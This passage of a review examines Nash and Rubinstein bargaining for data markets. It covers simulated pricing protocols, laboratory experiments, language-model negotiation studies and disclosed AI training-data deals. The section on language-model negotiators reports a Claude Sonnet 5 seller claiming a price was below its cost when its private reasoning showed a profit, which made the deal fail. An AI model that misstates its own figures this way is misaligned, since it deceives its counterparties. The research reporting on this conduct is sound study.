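With a cost of 1 per round, negotiations on the Titanic data lasted about 24 rounds. The buyer's profit before costs fell only from 170.0 to 162.6, but the seller received just 2.81. If each side bears the full cost, as the set-up for this dataset seems to imply, the seller ends up about 21 worse off than if it hadn't negotiated. The stopping rules don't prevent this because they compare the current round with the next one, not the total cost with the payment.

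In another experiment, neither side knew the gains in advance, and each trained a small neural network during the talks to predict them. The seller's network predicted the gain from a bundle, and the buyer's predicted the gain from a quote. The first 100 rounds were for exploration, and the talks could not end during them.

| Dataset and model | Buyer's profit, known gains | Buyer's profit, estimated gains | Standard deviation, estimated gains |
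|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, random forest | 170.0 | 117.8 | 46.7 |
| Titanic, neural network | 210.2 | 144.5 | 94.4 |
| Credit cards, random forest | 4.06 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Credit cards, neural network | 14.72 | 7.41 | 0.09 |
| Census, random forest | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Census, neural network | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.12 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that bargaining with estimates is comparable to bargaining with known gains in most cases. That seems generous, since the buyer loses about 30% of its profit on the Titanic data and about half on the credit card data. On the Titanic data with random forests, the seller's payment also falls, from 2.92 to 2.29. The payments on the other two datasets are hard to trust. The payment rule never gives the seller less than the base payment, but with random forests the average payment is 0.64 on the credit card data and 0.55 on the census data, below the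 average base payments of 1.41 and 1.29.

The exploration rounds would also cost something in practice. At 0.1 per round, 100 rounds would cost the Titanic seller 10, more than four times what it receives.

### Prices for privacy

Rubinstein's formula is the most common way to apply bargaining theory in a data-trading system, because it calculates a single price from two discount factors. The system's designers must decide how to obtain those factors.

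Jung and Park (2019), in *Privacy Bargaining with Fairness*, apply the formula to personal data protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results a buyer sees so that they reveal little about any one person. A lower value of the parameter epsilon means more noise and stronger privacy, but less accurate results, so the buyer pays per unit of epsilon.

A market manager collects a unit price from each seller and each buyer, matches them and sets the price

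w × (seller's price) + (1 − w) × (buyer's price)

where w is Rubinstein's share for the side that proposes first. The discount factors come from the prices themselves. A seller with a high asking price counts as sensitive about privacy and therefore patient, while a buyer that offers a high price counts as needing the data and therefore impatient.

A higher asking price then raises both the gap to be divided and the seller's share of it. Suppose the seller asks for 6, the buyer offers 4 and both discount factors are 0.5. The seller's weight is two thirds and the price is 5.33. If the seller asks for 8 and its discount factor rises to 0.7 as a result, its weight becomes 0.77 and the price 7.08. Jung and Park try to keep traders honest by recording each trader's losses relative to its stated price and compensating for them in later trades. But overstating the price also increases a seller's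 recorded loss, so the correction seems to reward exaggeration. Matching limits this exaggeration, because buyers prefer sellers who ask for less.

In the system's final step, a buyer with money left buys extra epsilon at a price more favourable to the sellers. This step maximises a mixture of the buyer's profit and the product of its sellers' accounts. For a given total, that product is larger when the accounts are more equal, as with the Nash product.

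Jung and Park tested the system on 400 invented sellers and 10 invented buyers over 100 rounds of trade. Unlike the other simulations in this section, theirs did not use a real dataset. They compared the system with an earlier mechanism called balanced pricing. The table shows cumulative profits.

| Method | Median seller | Worst-off seller | Median buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's formula only | 161 | −6,530 | 76,071 |
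| With compensation for past losses | 222 | −6,457 | 82,067 |
| With the final step as well | 2,028 | −809 | 26,451 |
| Balanced pricing | 2,378 | −6,206 | 84,469 |

There are 40 sellers for every buyer, which explains part of the gap between them. But 40 median sellers together still earn only about 6,400 under Rubinstein's formula, less than a tenth of what the median buyer earns. The bargaining step alone therefore does little for sellers, and nearly all the improvement comes from the final step, a redistribution rule.

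The full system mainly protects the worst-off sellers, while the median seller does slightly better under balanced pricing. In a larger market with 1,200 sellers and 20 buyers, 170 sellers ended with a loss under the full system, compared with 923 under balanced pricing. Sellers' losses also matter to buyers if sellers that lose money leave the market, as Jung and Park assume. The protection weakens when buyers have smaller budgets, because those buyers have less to share.

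*X-NegoBox* (2026) describes a more recent system for negotiating privacy budgets between households that trade energy data. About 60% of the simulated requests were accepted, and the average acceptance rate varied by only about two percentage points between datasets. A looser privacy limit allowed more deals. The study presents the stable rate as a strength, since an operator would not need to retune the system for each region. The stable rate may also mean that the negotiation rules affect the outcome much more than the data does. The study lists the lack of user tests as one of its limitations.

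### Buyers who bargain as a group

*Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (Mi, Han and Chen, 2025) extends Rubinstein's game to several sellers and buyers. The buyers form an alliance, which bargains with each seller in turn over that seller's dataset.

The model first measures how useful each dataset is to each buyer. It does so with the Shapley value, which is a dataset's average contribution to the accuracy of the buyer's model over all the combinations of datasets it could join. Each buyer's budget is then divided among the sellers in proportion to these values. The trading platform also scores each dataset for accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. A weighted sum of usefulness and quality gives the buyer's satisfaction I, and the buyer's discount factor is

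1 / (1 + e^(kI))

where k is a constant between 7 and 20. The more a dataset satisfies a buyer, the less patient the model makes that buyer. With k = 10 and a satisfaction of 0.5, the discount factor is below 0.01, so the buyer has almost no patience.

This approach treats eagerness as impatience, but the two are separate in Rubinstein's game. A buyer that wants the data more places a higher value on it, which already raises the price by increasing the surplus. Here the dataset's usefulness both raises the alliance's budget for it and lowers the alliance's patience, so usefulness counts twice toward the price.

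The price formula also allows for the buyers' doubts about the seller's strategy. If they are certain that the seller will ask for a high price, it reduces to Rubinstein's:

P = r + (1 − d2)(B − r) / (1 − d1d2)

where r is the seller's reservation price, B the alliance's budget for the dataset, and d1 and d2 the discount factors of the seller and the buyers. The general formula as printed contains the budget in one place where the preceding line of the derivation has the reservation price. With the misprint, the seller would gain nothing in this special case.

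Even the corrected version can give a price above the buyers' budget. In the simulations, the buyers believe there is a 90% chance of a high price. If the reservation price is 300, the budget is 800, the seller's lowest profit margin is 50% and the buyers have no patience, the formula gives a price of 839. The buyers accept this price because they see a 10% chance of paying only 450. The prices that Mi and colleagues report, however, are all within the buyers' budgets.

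The model was tested on about 20,000 online newsgroup posts, sorted by topic, with four sellers and four buyers. The test measured how much a seller gains by being the only one to own a topic. The table gives each seller's profit above its reservation price.

| Seller 1's data | Buyers' needs | Seller 1 | Other three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exclusive topic, within 30% of all the data | Differ | 1,132 | 48, 63, 66 |
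| An exclusive topic, within 30% of all the data | All want everything | 584 | 331, 502, 385 |
| Only the exclusive topic | Differ | 296 | 183, 220, 226 |
| Only the exclusive topic | All want everything | 25 | 373, 369, 366 |
| Same topics and amount as the others | Differ | 218 | 231, 430, 521 |
| Same topics and amount as the others | All want everything | 333 | 340, 329, 401 |

A topic that only one seller has is worth most when some buyers specifically need it. A seller with only that topic does badly when every buyer wants all the topics, because its dataset adds little to any buyer's model.

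Mi and colleagues find no significant difference between sellers with equal data, but profits in the fifth row range from 218 to 521. These sellers differ only in numbers that the simulation drew at random, such as quality scores and reservation prices, so chance can shift a profit by about 300. The gap between 1,132 and 48 is much larger than this, but the gap between 584 and 502 is small enough to be due to chance. The tables do not report how much profits vary over repeated runs, and the study tests no other pricing method, so the simulations cannot show that this one sets better prices.

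### A one-round protocol for machine learning data

Two protocols from a 2025 workshop on the data economy give the traders simple rules for making and accepting offers instead of using Rubinstein's formula. *UxV-DPN* (Baghcheband, Soares and Reis, 2025) simulates five programs that each train a model on their own data and buy data from one another. Each program starts with a budget of 1,000.

The seller estimates the value of a batch of data from how much it contributes to a model's accuracy, and multiplies this by its willingness to sell. The buyer multiplies the same estimate by a number that depends on its accuracy and remaining budget. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the seller's price. If the seller's price is more than 25% above the buyer's figure, the buyer walks away. Otherwise the buyer offers its own figure, which the seller accepts if it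 is less than 25% below the asking price.

The seller's test never rejects a counter-offer. If the buyer's figure is 80, for example, the buyer makes a counter-offer only when the seller asks for at most 100, so the offer is at most 20% below the asking price. When they trade, the price is therefore always the lower of the two figures, whereas the Nash solution would set it halfway between them whenever the buyer's figure is higher. Both sides multiply the same estimate of the data's value, so the estimate cancels out when their figures are compared. Whether they trade depends on the two multipliers, and so mainly on budgets and accuracy rather than the quality of the batch.

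Baghcheband and colleagues ran the protocol on 48 public datasets, with ten rounds of trade and ten repetitions. Accuracy was about 5% higher than when the programs did not trade. Under a fixed-price rule, in which the buyer pays the asking price if it has the money, accuracy rose by about 6%, at nearly double the cost. Baghcheband and colleagues conclude that their protocol is more cost-effective.

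Most of what a buyer saves is a loss to the seller, and each of the five programs in this market both buys and sells. Payments between them add up to zero, so the group as a whole does slightly better under the fixed price, which leads to more accurate models. Judging whether the protocol balances the two sides, as its designers intend, would require comparing sellers' profits.

### Negotiating several terms at once

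Real licences set other terms besides the price. In *MINiDM*, Gheisari, Salas and colleagues (2025) let two programs negotiate six terms together: which part of the data the buyer gets, who may use it, for how long, for what purpose, what they may do with it, and the price. The system checks every offer against privacy rules and blocks, for example, a request to use the data for marketing if the seller has not allowed it.

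Each side gives every term a score between 0 and 1, raises the score to the power of that term's importance weight, and multiplies the results to get its value for the deal. Each side's weights add up to 1. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero to both sides, the Nash product is the product of their two values. Suppose the hospital group and the drug company negotiate only the price and the length of the licence, and each term is a fixed amount that they divide between them. The group gives the price a weight of 0.8 and the length 0.2, while the company's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The Nash solution then divides each term in proportion to the two sides' weights for it.

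| Division | Group's share of the price range | Group's share of the length range | Group's utility | Company's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each term split evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash solution | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both sides gain because each gives way on the term that matters less to it. Talks about the price alone would miss this.

MINiDM's programs negotiate by taking turns making offers rather than by calculating the Nash solution. Each new offer must be better for the side making it than the other side's last offer, but worse for that side than its own previous offer. Gheisari and colleagues argue that such offers converge to an agreement that neither side could improve without hurting the other. However, the limits on the offers do not imply, as they claim, that each offer must come closer to a fixed point by a constant factor. Their condition for an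 efficient deal also includes only one side's weights, whereas an efficient trade between the price and the length must depend on both sides' weights.

The experiments used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaigns to compare MINiDM with a take-it-or-leave-it offer and with monotonic concession, a standard protocol in which both sides give way step by step. MINiDM reached agreement most often when 70% to 90% of the two sides' preferences overlapped, and its deals came closest to equal utilities. Its agreement rate dropped sharply when preferences overlapped little, because a very low score on one term lowers the whole product. Monotonic concession needed fewer rounds, and the gap in computing effort grew with the number of terms. Gheisari and colleagues show these results as curves and do not state the size of the differences.

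A fuller version, *A game theory approach for negotiating in data marketplaces* (2026), adds gym workout data and sensor data, and tests both a greedy strategy and a concession-based one. Gheisari and colleagues again report better results than the two rival protocols, with higher agreement rates, higher utilities, and a balance between the two sides' utilities up to 49% better.

The improvement in balance is hard to interpret. The 2025 version defines fairness as 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two utilities to the larger one. This compares the two sides' utilities directly, although under Nash's third axiom the scale of each side's payoffs is arbitrary. The measure also leaves out the disagreement point. A deal that gives both sides 0.5 counts as perfectly fair even if, without a deal, the seller would have had 0.45 and the buyer nothing.

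## Experiments with people and language models as negotiators

The programs in the simulations could make only the moves their designers had written, but people and language models choose their own offers, so experiments with them can test whether negotiators reach the outcome the Nash solution predicts. These experiments mostly concern goods other than data, such as dollar bills, lottery tickets, second-hand items and wholesale orders. Their findings on how two sides divide a gain should still apply to data, because the price formula treats a dataset like any other good once V, c and the disagreement payoffs are fixed. However, the experiments leave out two features of data sales. A data buyer often doesn't know what the data is worth to them, whereas negotiators in the experiments knew the good's value to them or had the figures to work it out. Data can also be copied and resold, which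 was not possible with the goods in the experiments.

### Splitting a dollar and splitting chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of male students who bargained face to face. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide and would lose it if they could not agree. All ten split it equally, as Pareto optimality and symmetry require.

Another ten pairs had a dollar to split, but one player could receive no more than 60 cents. The Nash solution is still an even split, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the limited player only 37.5 cents. All ten pairs chose 50 cents each.

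The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the value of a chip does not affect the division and each player gets 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. Every pair instead gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth 1 cent, so that both earned 40 cents.

This failure would go unnoticed in an ordinary price negotiation, where each unit the data buyer pays is a unit the data seller receives, so the Nash solution gives both sides equal gains in money. Equal gains and the Nash solution differ when a unit of the price is worth less to one side. Suppose the hospital group must give the state half of its profit on the sale. At a price P, the group then gains (P − 20)/2 and the drug company gains 100 − P. The Nash price is still 60, where the group gains 20 and the company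 40. Negotiators who equalise their gains, as the students did, would choose 73.3, where each side gains 26.7.

### Knowing the other side's prize

Nydegger and Owen treated money as if it measured payoffs directly, which is wrong for anyone who dislikes risk. Roth and Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. A player who wins either the prize or nothing wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. The share of tickets therefore measures the payoff, and the size of the prize changes only the scale, so the Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are.

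In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982), anonymous players exchanged messages through computer terminals. Both players knew both prizes in 11 pairs, while in the other 8 each player knew only their own prize. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average.

| Prizes of players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could get | Nash prediction | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
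|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100 | 0 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 0 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes were unequal, both players would have had the same expected winnings if the one with the smaller prize received 50 more tickets than the other. Players who knew both prizes settled somewhere between that division and an even split of the tickets. They agreed on the even split, as the Nash solution predicts, only when they did not know how much the other could win, although this knowledge could not change anything the solution depends on.

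A follow-up by Roth and Malouf shows that the Nash solution can predict poorly even when players do not know each other's payoffs. In the experiment, 46 pairs divided chips, and in some games player 1 could gain two chips for every chip that player 2 gave up. Scale invariance implies that player 1 should end up with 37.5 more chips than player 2 in these games. Players who knew only the value of their own chips instead divided them about equally, with an average gap of between 2 and 7 chips. A data seller and a data buyer who do not know each other's gains might similarly settle on something that looks the same to both, such as the midpoint between their opening offers.

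In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge of the prizes affects bargaining. One player could win $20 and the other $5, and the Nash solution again gives each half of the tickets. The experiment's eight versions varied who knew both prizes (neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both) and whether the instructions made it common knowledge who knew what. According to Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Talks failed more often when it was not common knowledge who knew what.

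Roth and Schoumaker argue that such information changes what each side expects the other to accept. They imagine someone who has bargained many times against opponents secretly told to concede 80% of the money. A new opponent who knows this record would find it risky to demand half. In their experiment, players with different expectations obtained different payoffs. A public record of high prices might help data sellers in the same way, which fits Li's suggestion that reputation determines which of several equilibrium prices the two sides reach.

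Fairness also matters when the negotiators differ in patience. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model in which players adjust gradually and tend to refuse unequal offers fitted the results.

### Twenty-five million negotiations on eBay

Students dividing a few dollars may not bargain like traders. A 2020 study by Backus and co-authors examined over 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers take turns proposing prices for listed items. According to Bergemann and colleagues' summary, more patient buyers paid lower prices, which agrees with Rubinstein's model. Experienced traders captured more of the surplus, which is a reason to drop the symmetry axiom when one side negotiates professionally.

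Sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose during the talks. Rubinstein's game predicts immediate agreement, so these gradual concessions fit models with private information better. People also bargained differently over cheap and expensive items, because each negotiation has a fixed cost. Data deals probably show the same effect, since a lawyer may need as much time for a $3,000 licence as for a $300,000 one.

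eBay's records contain offers but not reservation prices, so they cannot show directly whether traders maximise the product of their gains. Laboratory experiments can, because the researchers choose the reservation prices, and language models have made such experiments cheap to run in large numbers.

### Disclosure and the last offer

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of identical language models bargain over a single good. The seller had a cost c and the buyer a value v, both between 20 and 100, and they took turns to name a price p. Talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the final message could only accept or reject. With coarse information, each side knew only its own figure and whether a profitable price existed. With full information, both sides knew v and c. Each of ten models negotiated 30 times for every combination of length and information.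 The study measured the results with a normalised Nash score:

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

This score is the Nash product divided by its largest possible value. An even split scores 1, while failed talks and deals that give one side everything score 0. For the hospital records, a price of 60 scores 1, a price of 76 scores 0.84 and a price of 95 scores about 0.23.

With four messages, full information raised the agreement rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 70% to 93.3%, but the deals were much more one-sided, and their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With failed talks included, the average score fell from about 0.59 to 0.22.

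Game theory explains much of this. The number of messages was always even, so the side that opened also made the last offer, and neither side lost anything by waiting. With full information, the equilibrium therefore gives the whole surplus to the side that opened, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's result on deadlines. The table shows sellers' average share of the surplus when they reached a deal.

| Model | Messages | Information | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
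|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | Full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

In two-message talks with full information, GPT-5.1 came very close to the equilibrium.

Longer talks moved several models away from the equilibrium and towards the Nash solution. With full information, as talks lengthened from two messages to six, the average score among agreements rose from 0.06 to 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. xAI's Grok 4.7 kept most of the advantage of making the first offer. In six-message talks with full information, GPT-5.1 asked for more in 13 of its 17 last offers than it had in its previous offer.

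At six messages, full information improved the overall score of seven of the ten models. It lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, with Grok 4.7 falling from 0.71 to 0.17. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort. With 30 negotiations per condition, small differences between models could be due to chance.

Without disclosure, bluffing can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, as it can in the models with private information. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the good at 26.6. The seller claimed that 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6 at that price. It then rejected a final offer of 26, and both sides got nothing.

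### Wholesale contracts and an equilibrium benchmark

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment over up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, but both sides know both discount factors. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game.

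In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of themselves. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while the equilibrium takes 1.25. After discounting, they kept only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. One reason for the delay was that sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units, the average of what high-demand and low-demand buyers need. In equilibrium, the seller makes an offer that separates the two kinds of buyer.

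Patience affected the division in the direction that theory predicts, but much less strongly. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Discount factors | Equilibrium | Model against its copy | Leading models from different providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

For the hospital records' surplus of 80, the equilibrium shares would give prices of about 90 and 27. The shares that models agreed on when bargaining with copies of themselves would give about 68 and 43. All nine models divided the surplus more equally than in equilibrium, as people tend to do.

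When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus also varied by provider, from 40% with OpenAI's models to 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The settings favoured the patient seller more often than the patient buyer, so an average of 40% is not in itself a sign of bias. The rules of the game are a less likely explanation for the 30-point gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, because the settings were the same. When Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini-3-Pro, the buyer got 79% of the surplus, but when they swapped roles the buyer got 61%.

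Liang and Xu point out that whoever deploys an agent can choose the patience written into its instructions, regardless of their actual loss from delay. A drug company that cannot wait could still instruct its agent to act patiently. In the experiment, both agents took the stated discount factors as true. A real data seller would have no reason to believe a buyer's claim to be patient, so the claim would probably affect the price less.

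### How training changes the bargaining weight

In their April 2026 study, Bergemann and colleagues had five language models from 2025 negotiate over 600 consumer products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew only its own reservation price, and the seller posted the opening price.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost on average and then conceded quickly. It captured 77% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. DeepSeek-V3, which opened lowest relative to its cost, captured 49.6% as a seller. If these shares served as the hospital group's bargaining weight, the price would be about 82 with o3 and 60 with DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, kept the least surplus (24.3%) and closed the fewest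 deals (86.4%). Every model's instructions recommended ambitious opening offers, so the results partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller open models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. First, the models learned to imitate negotiations that another model had conducted with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most cases, but in some cases it made them refuse too many deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter version closed 97.3% of the possible deals before this training and 49.3% after it.

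Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then raised its rate to 99%, but its share of the surplus fell back to 40.2%, almost the same as before any training. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward. A model received nothing for the outcome whether it walked away or agreed to a loss, so it learned to close deals. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) argues that models trained on human negotiations copy people's departures from the Nash solution.

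### Which assumptions would fail in data sales

Symmetry is most likely to fail when the surplus is large, as it often is for data. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, when v exceeded c by more than 35, full information lowered the scores of all four OpenAI models and raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 at every negotiation length. When different models negotiated with each other, full information helped every pairing if v exceeded c by no more than 15. With a large surplus, it lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points out of 100. A hospital group should therefore find out which model the drug company uses, and which side will make the last offer, before letting the two agents see both reservation prices.

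Knowing the buyer's value may also be of little use to a data seller that can only accept or refuse an offer. In two-message negotiations, giving exact figures to the seller alone increased the seller's gain for all ten models when the seller made the offer, but the gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten when the buyer made it.

The Nash solution also assumes that neither side accepts a deal worse than no deal. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the three leading models never accepted such a deal, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two without step-by-step reasoning, did so in 36% and 20% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, tried to accept a loss in 13 of 180 negotiations with limited information, usually after its own explanation had recommended refusal. Software that blocks any price beyond a fixed limit would prevent this if the limit is right. Liang and Xu's buyers,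 who had to estimate their profit from uncertain demand, accepted losses in 5.1% of cases. Sellers, who only had to compare the payment with their costs, accepted losses in 1.4%. A data buyer's profit is even harder to estimate, particularly if its agent first sees the records inside secure hardware.

Pareto optimality is easy to achieve when price is the only term, but harder for licences with several terms. Erdogan and colleagues had models exchange two kinds of goods, and GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum when the models knew each other's exact valuations. Counteroffers that increased one side's gains but reduced the other's by more became more common. With ten kinds of goods, full information improved the results of nine of the ten models, because good exchanges were harder to find without it. Disclosing valuations is therefore probably more useful when negotiating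 a licence that also covers purpose, duration and access than when negotiating price alone.

None of the three studies tests scale invariance, the axiom that people violated most clearly, because all three measure both sides' gains in the same units. It is an open question whether a language model would agree on a price of 60 or 73.3 when a hospital group keeps only half of its profit.

An analyst could still use the price formula for software agents by estimating the weight w from past negotiations between the same two models, in the same roles and with the same instructions. The estimate would need updating whenever one side changed its model or its prompt. The formula would also predict the average price over many sales much better than the price of any single sale. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, patience, demand, the model's capability tier and which side opened together explained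 only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share.

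## Evidence from actual data deals and court cases

Testing the price formula on a real data sale requires knowing the agreed price, the data's value to the buyer, the seller's cost, and what each side would have had without a deal. Outsiders usually see an asking price, occasionally see the agreed price, and almost never see the other figures.

### Asking prices and private offers

Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2023), in *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, started with 180 marketplaces but could use only ten, mostly because the others don't let non-paying visitors browse. These ten and 30 sellers' own catalogues listed 215,075 products from 2,115 sellers. This total overstates the size of the commercial market because 198,743 of the products came from one marketplace where almost all the data is free. Of the 11,823 paid products, 4,162 had a clear price.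 The median was $1,417 a month for a subscription and $2,176 for a one-time purchase, and the highest one-time price was $500,000.

Azcoitia and colleagues predicted sellers' asking prices from the product descriptions with an R² above 0.84. The data's subject and volume accounted for 66% of the price. Sellers of similar data therefore seem to ask for similar prices. This doesn't test any bargaining theory, because a seller might ask for a high price either because the data is valuable or because the seller expects to keep most of the value.

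An asking price is also only a first offer. Sellers on AWS Data Exchange can make private offers, so the published price may be what customers pay if they don't negotiate.

Kennedy, Subramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Online Data Markets in 2022*, surveyed buyers and sellers on online data marketplaces and found that they spent most of their time and effort negotiating prices. This, like the gradual concessions on eBay, fits models with private information better than Rubinstein's game.

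### What a single price can reveal

Suppose an analyst somehow learns that the hospital group sold its records for 60, that the sale cost it 20, and that neither side had a fallback. By the price formula, the group's gain of 40 equals its bargaining weight times the surplus, and many combinations of weight and surplus give 40.

| Seller's bargaining weight | Surplus | Value of the records to the buyer |
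|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 160 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 70 |

An analyst who knew either the value or the bargaining weight could calculate the other, but real data deals rarely reveal either.

Records of offers and counter-offers would help in estimating what each side thinks the data is worth. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) uses the records of every offer on Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods, to estimate how much buyers and sellers valued used 128 GB iPhone 7s. A seller who makes a counter-offer must expect to do better with that price than with any other, so the counter-offer gives information about the seller's valuation. The method also uses buyers' choices between sellers, and it estimates what it costs buyers to keep searching.

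The method would be hard to apply to data for two reasons. Almost nobody records the offers, or at least nobody publishes them. Also, thousands of people sell the same model of phone, while a set of patient records may have one seller and three possible buyers. This is also why Li's prediction that identical sellers can settle on different prices remains untested.

### How hospitals and AI firms set their limits

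Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, tried to get around the missing records by studying how traders make decisions. They did fieldwork in China between 2022 and 2025, including more than 30 interviews. Buyers found it hard to verify quality before a purchase and relied on signals such as the seller's institutional standing. Sellers adjusted their minimum price based on how strictly they thought regulators were enforcing the law. After regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in 2022, sensitive sales became even harder to observe.

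Zhang and Zhu turned these rules into a simulated market in which hospitals sell data to AI firms. Each seller has a level s and each buyer a level z, both from 1 to 5, and the price is

P = s/(s + z) × (buyer's limit) + z/(s + z) × (seller's limit)

This is the asymmetric Nash solution with a seller's bargaining weight of s/(s + z), where s is the seller's level and z is the buyer's. If the seller's minimum price is 20 and the buyer's maximum is 100, a hospital at level 5 would charge a company at level 1 a price of 86.7. With the levels reversed, the price would be 33.3. The ratio is a modelling choice, since there were no observed prices to estimate it from. The seller's level affects the price in a second way, because buyers in the model are willing to pay more to a seller of higher standing.

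Zhang and Zhu also depart from Nash by setting a seller's new minimum at its current cost or its previous price, whichever is higher. Suppose a hospital with a cost of 20 sells its records for 60 to a company of equal level that values them at 100. The hospital then refuses to sell to the next company for less than 60. If that company also values the records at 100, it pays 80, and the one after that pays 90. A company that values them at 50 can't buy them, although a sale would create a surplus of 30. In the Nash solution, a past price matters only if it changes what the seller could get elsewhere. Real sellers may well behave as Zhang and Zhu assume, particularly if they fear that a discount will become known, but testing this would require a series of prices from the same seller.

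To estimate the price limits, Zhang and Zhu had a DeepSeek language model make thousands of hypothetical choices in the roles of hospitals and AI firms. They estimate that moving from the lightest to the strictest enforcement raises a hospital's minimum price for a small, low-risk dataset by about two thirds, while moving from the lowest to the highest privacy risk raises it by only about a sixth. I would be wary of the sizes of these effects, because they come from a language model's simulated choices and not from real hospitals' decisions.

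About 3.6% of the simulation's trades went through official data exchanges, consistent with an external estimate of below 4% for China. One matching figure is a weak check on the simulation, but if the estimate is right, exchange catalogues cover only a small part of the market.

Zhang and Zhu's main result is that welfare is highest when the buyer bears part of the liability for misuse. In the price formula, moving an expected legal cost of 10 from the hospital group to the drug company lowers the group's cost from 20 to 10 and the company's value from 100 to 90. The price falls from 60 to 50, and each side still gains 40. Shifting liability therefore creates value only if the buyer can prevent harm at lower cost than the seller, which is the reason Zhang and Zhu give for their result. Because the price depends on who bears liability, two prices are comparable only if their contracts divide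 liability in the same way.

### Seventy-three deals for AI training data

Licences for AI training data are probably the best documented data deals of recent years, since news organisations and listed companies often announce them. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 of them, dated from 2016 to 2025. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. News was the most common type of content, with 26 deals, followed by images with 16. Only 16 of the 73 deals had a public price, and the table shows some of these.

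| Data seller | Data buyer | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| Tempus (health data) | Undisclosed | $72.8 million |
| Taylor & Francis | Undisclosed | $65 million |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year |
| Wiley | A large technology company | $44 million |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI | $25–50 million each |
| HarperCollins | Undisclosed | $2,500 per book |

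Jia and colleagues add the disclosed amounts up to $677.3 million. That total counts one year of Reddit's payments but all five years of News Corp's. Press reports at the time said that part of the News Corp figure was credits for using OpenAI's products, so it isn't a pure cash price.

The four Shutterstock deals come closest to a natural experiment. The same seller licensed images to four buyers in the same year, so any price differences should mostly reflect what each buyer stood to gain, its fallback and its bargaining strength. But the top of the published price range is twice the bottom, which is too wide to show whether the prices differed.

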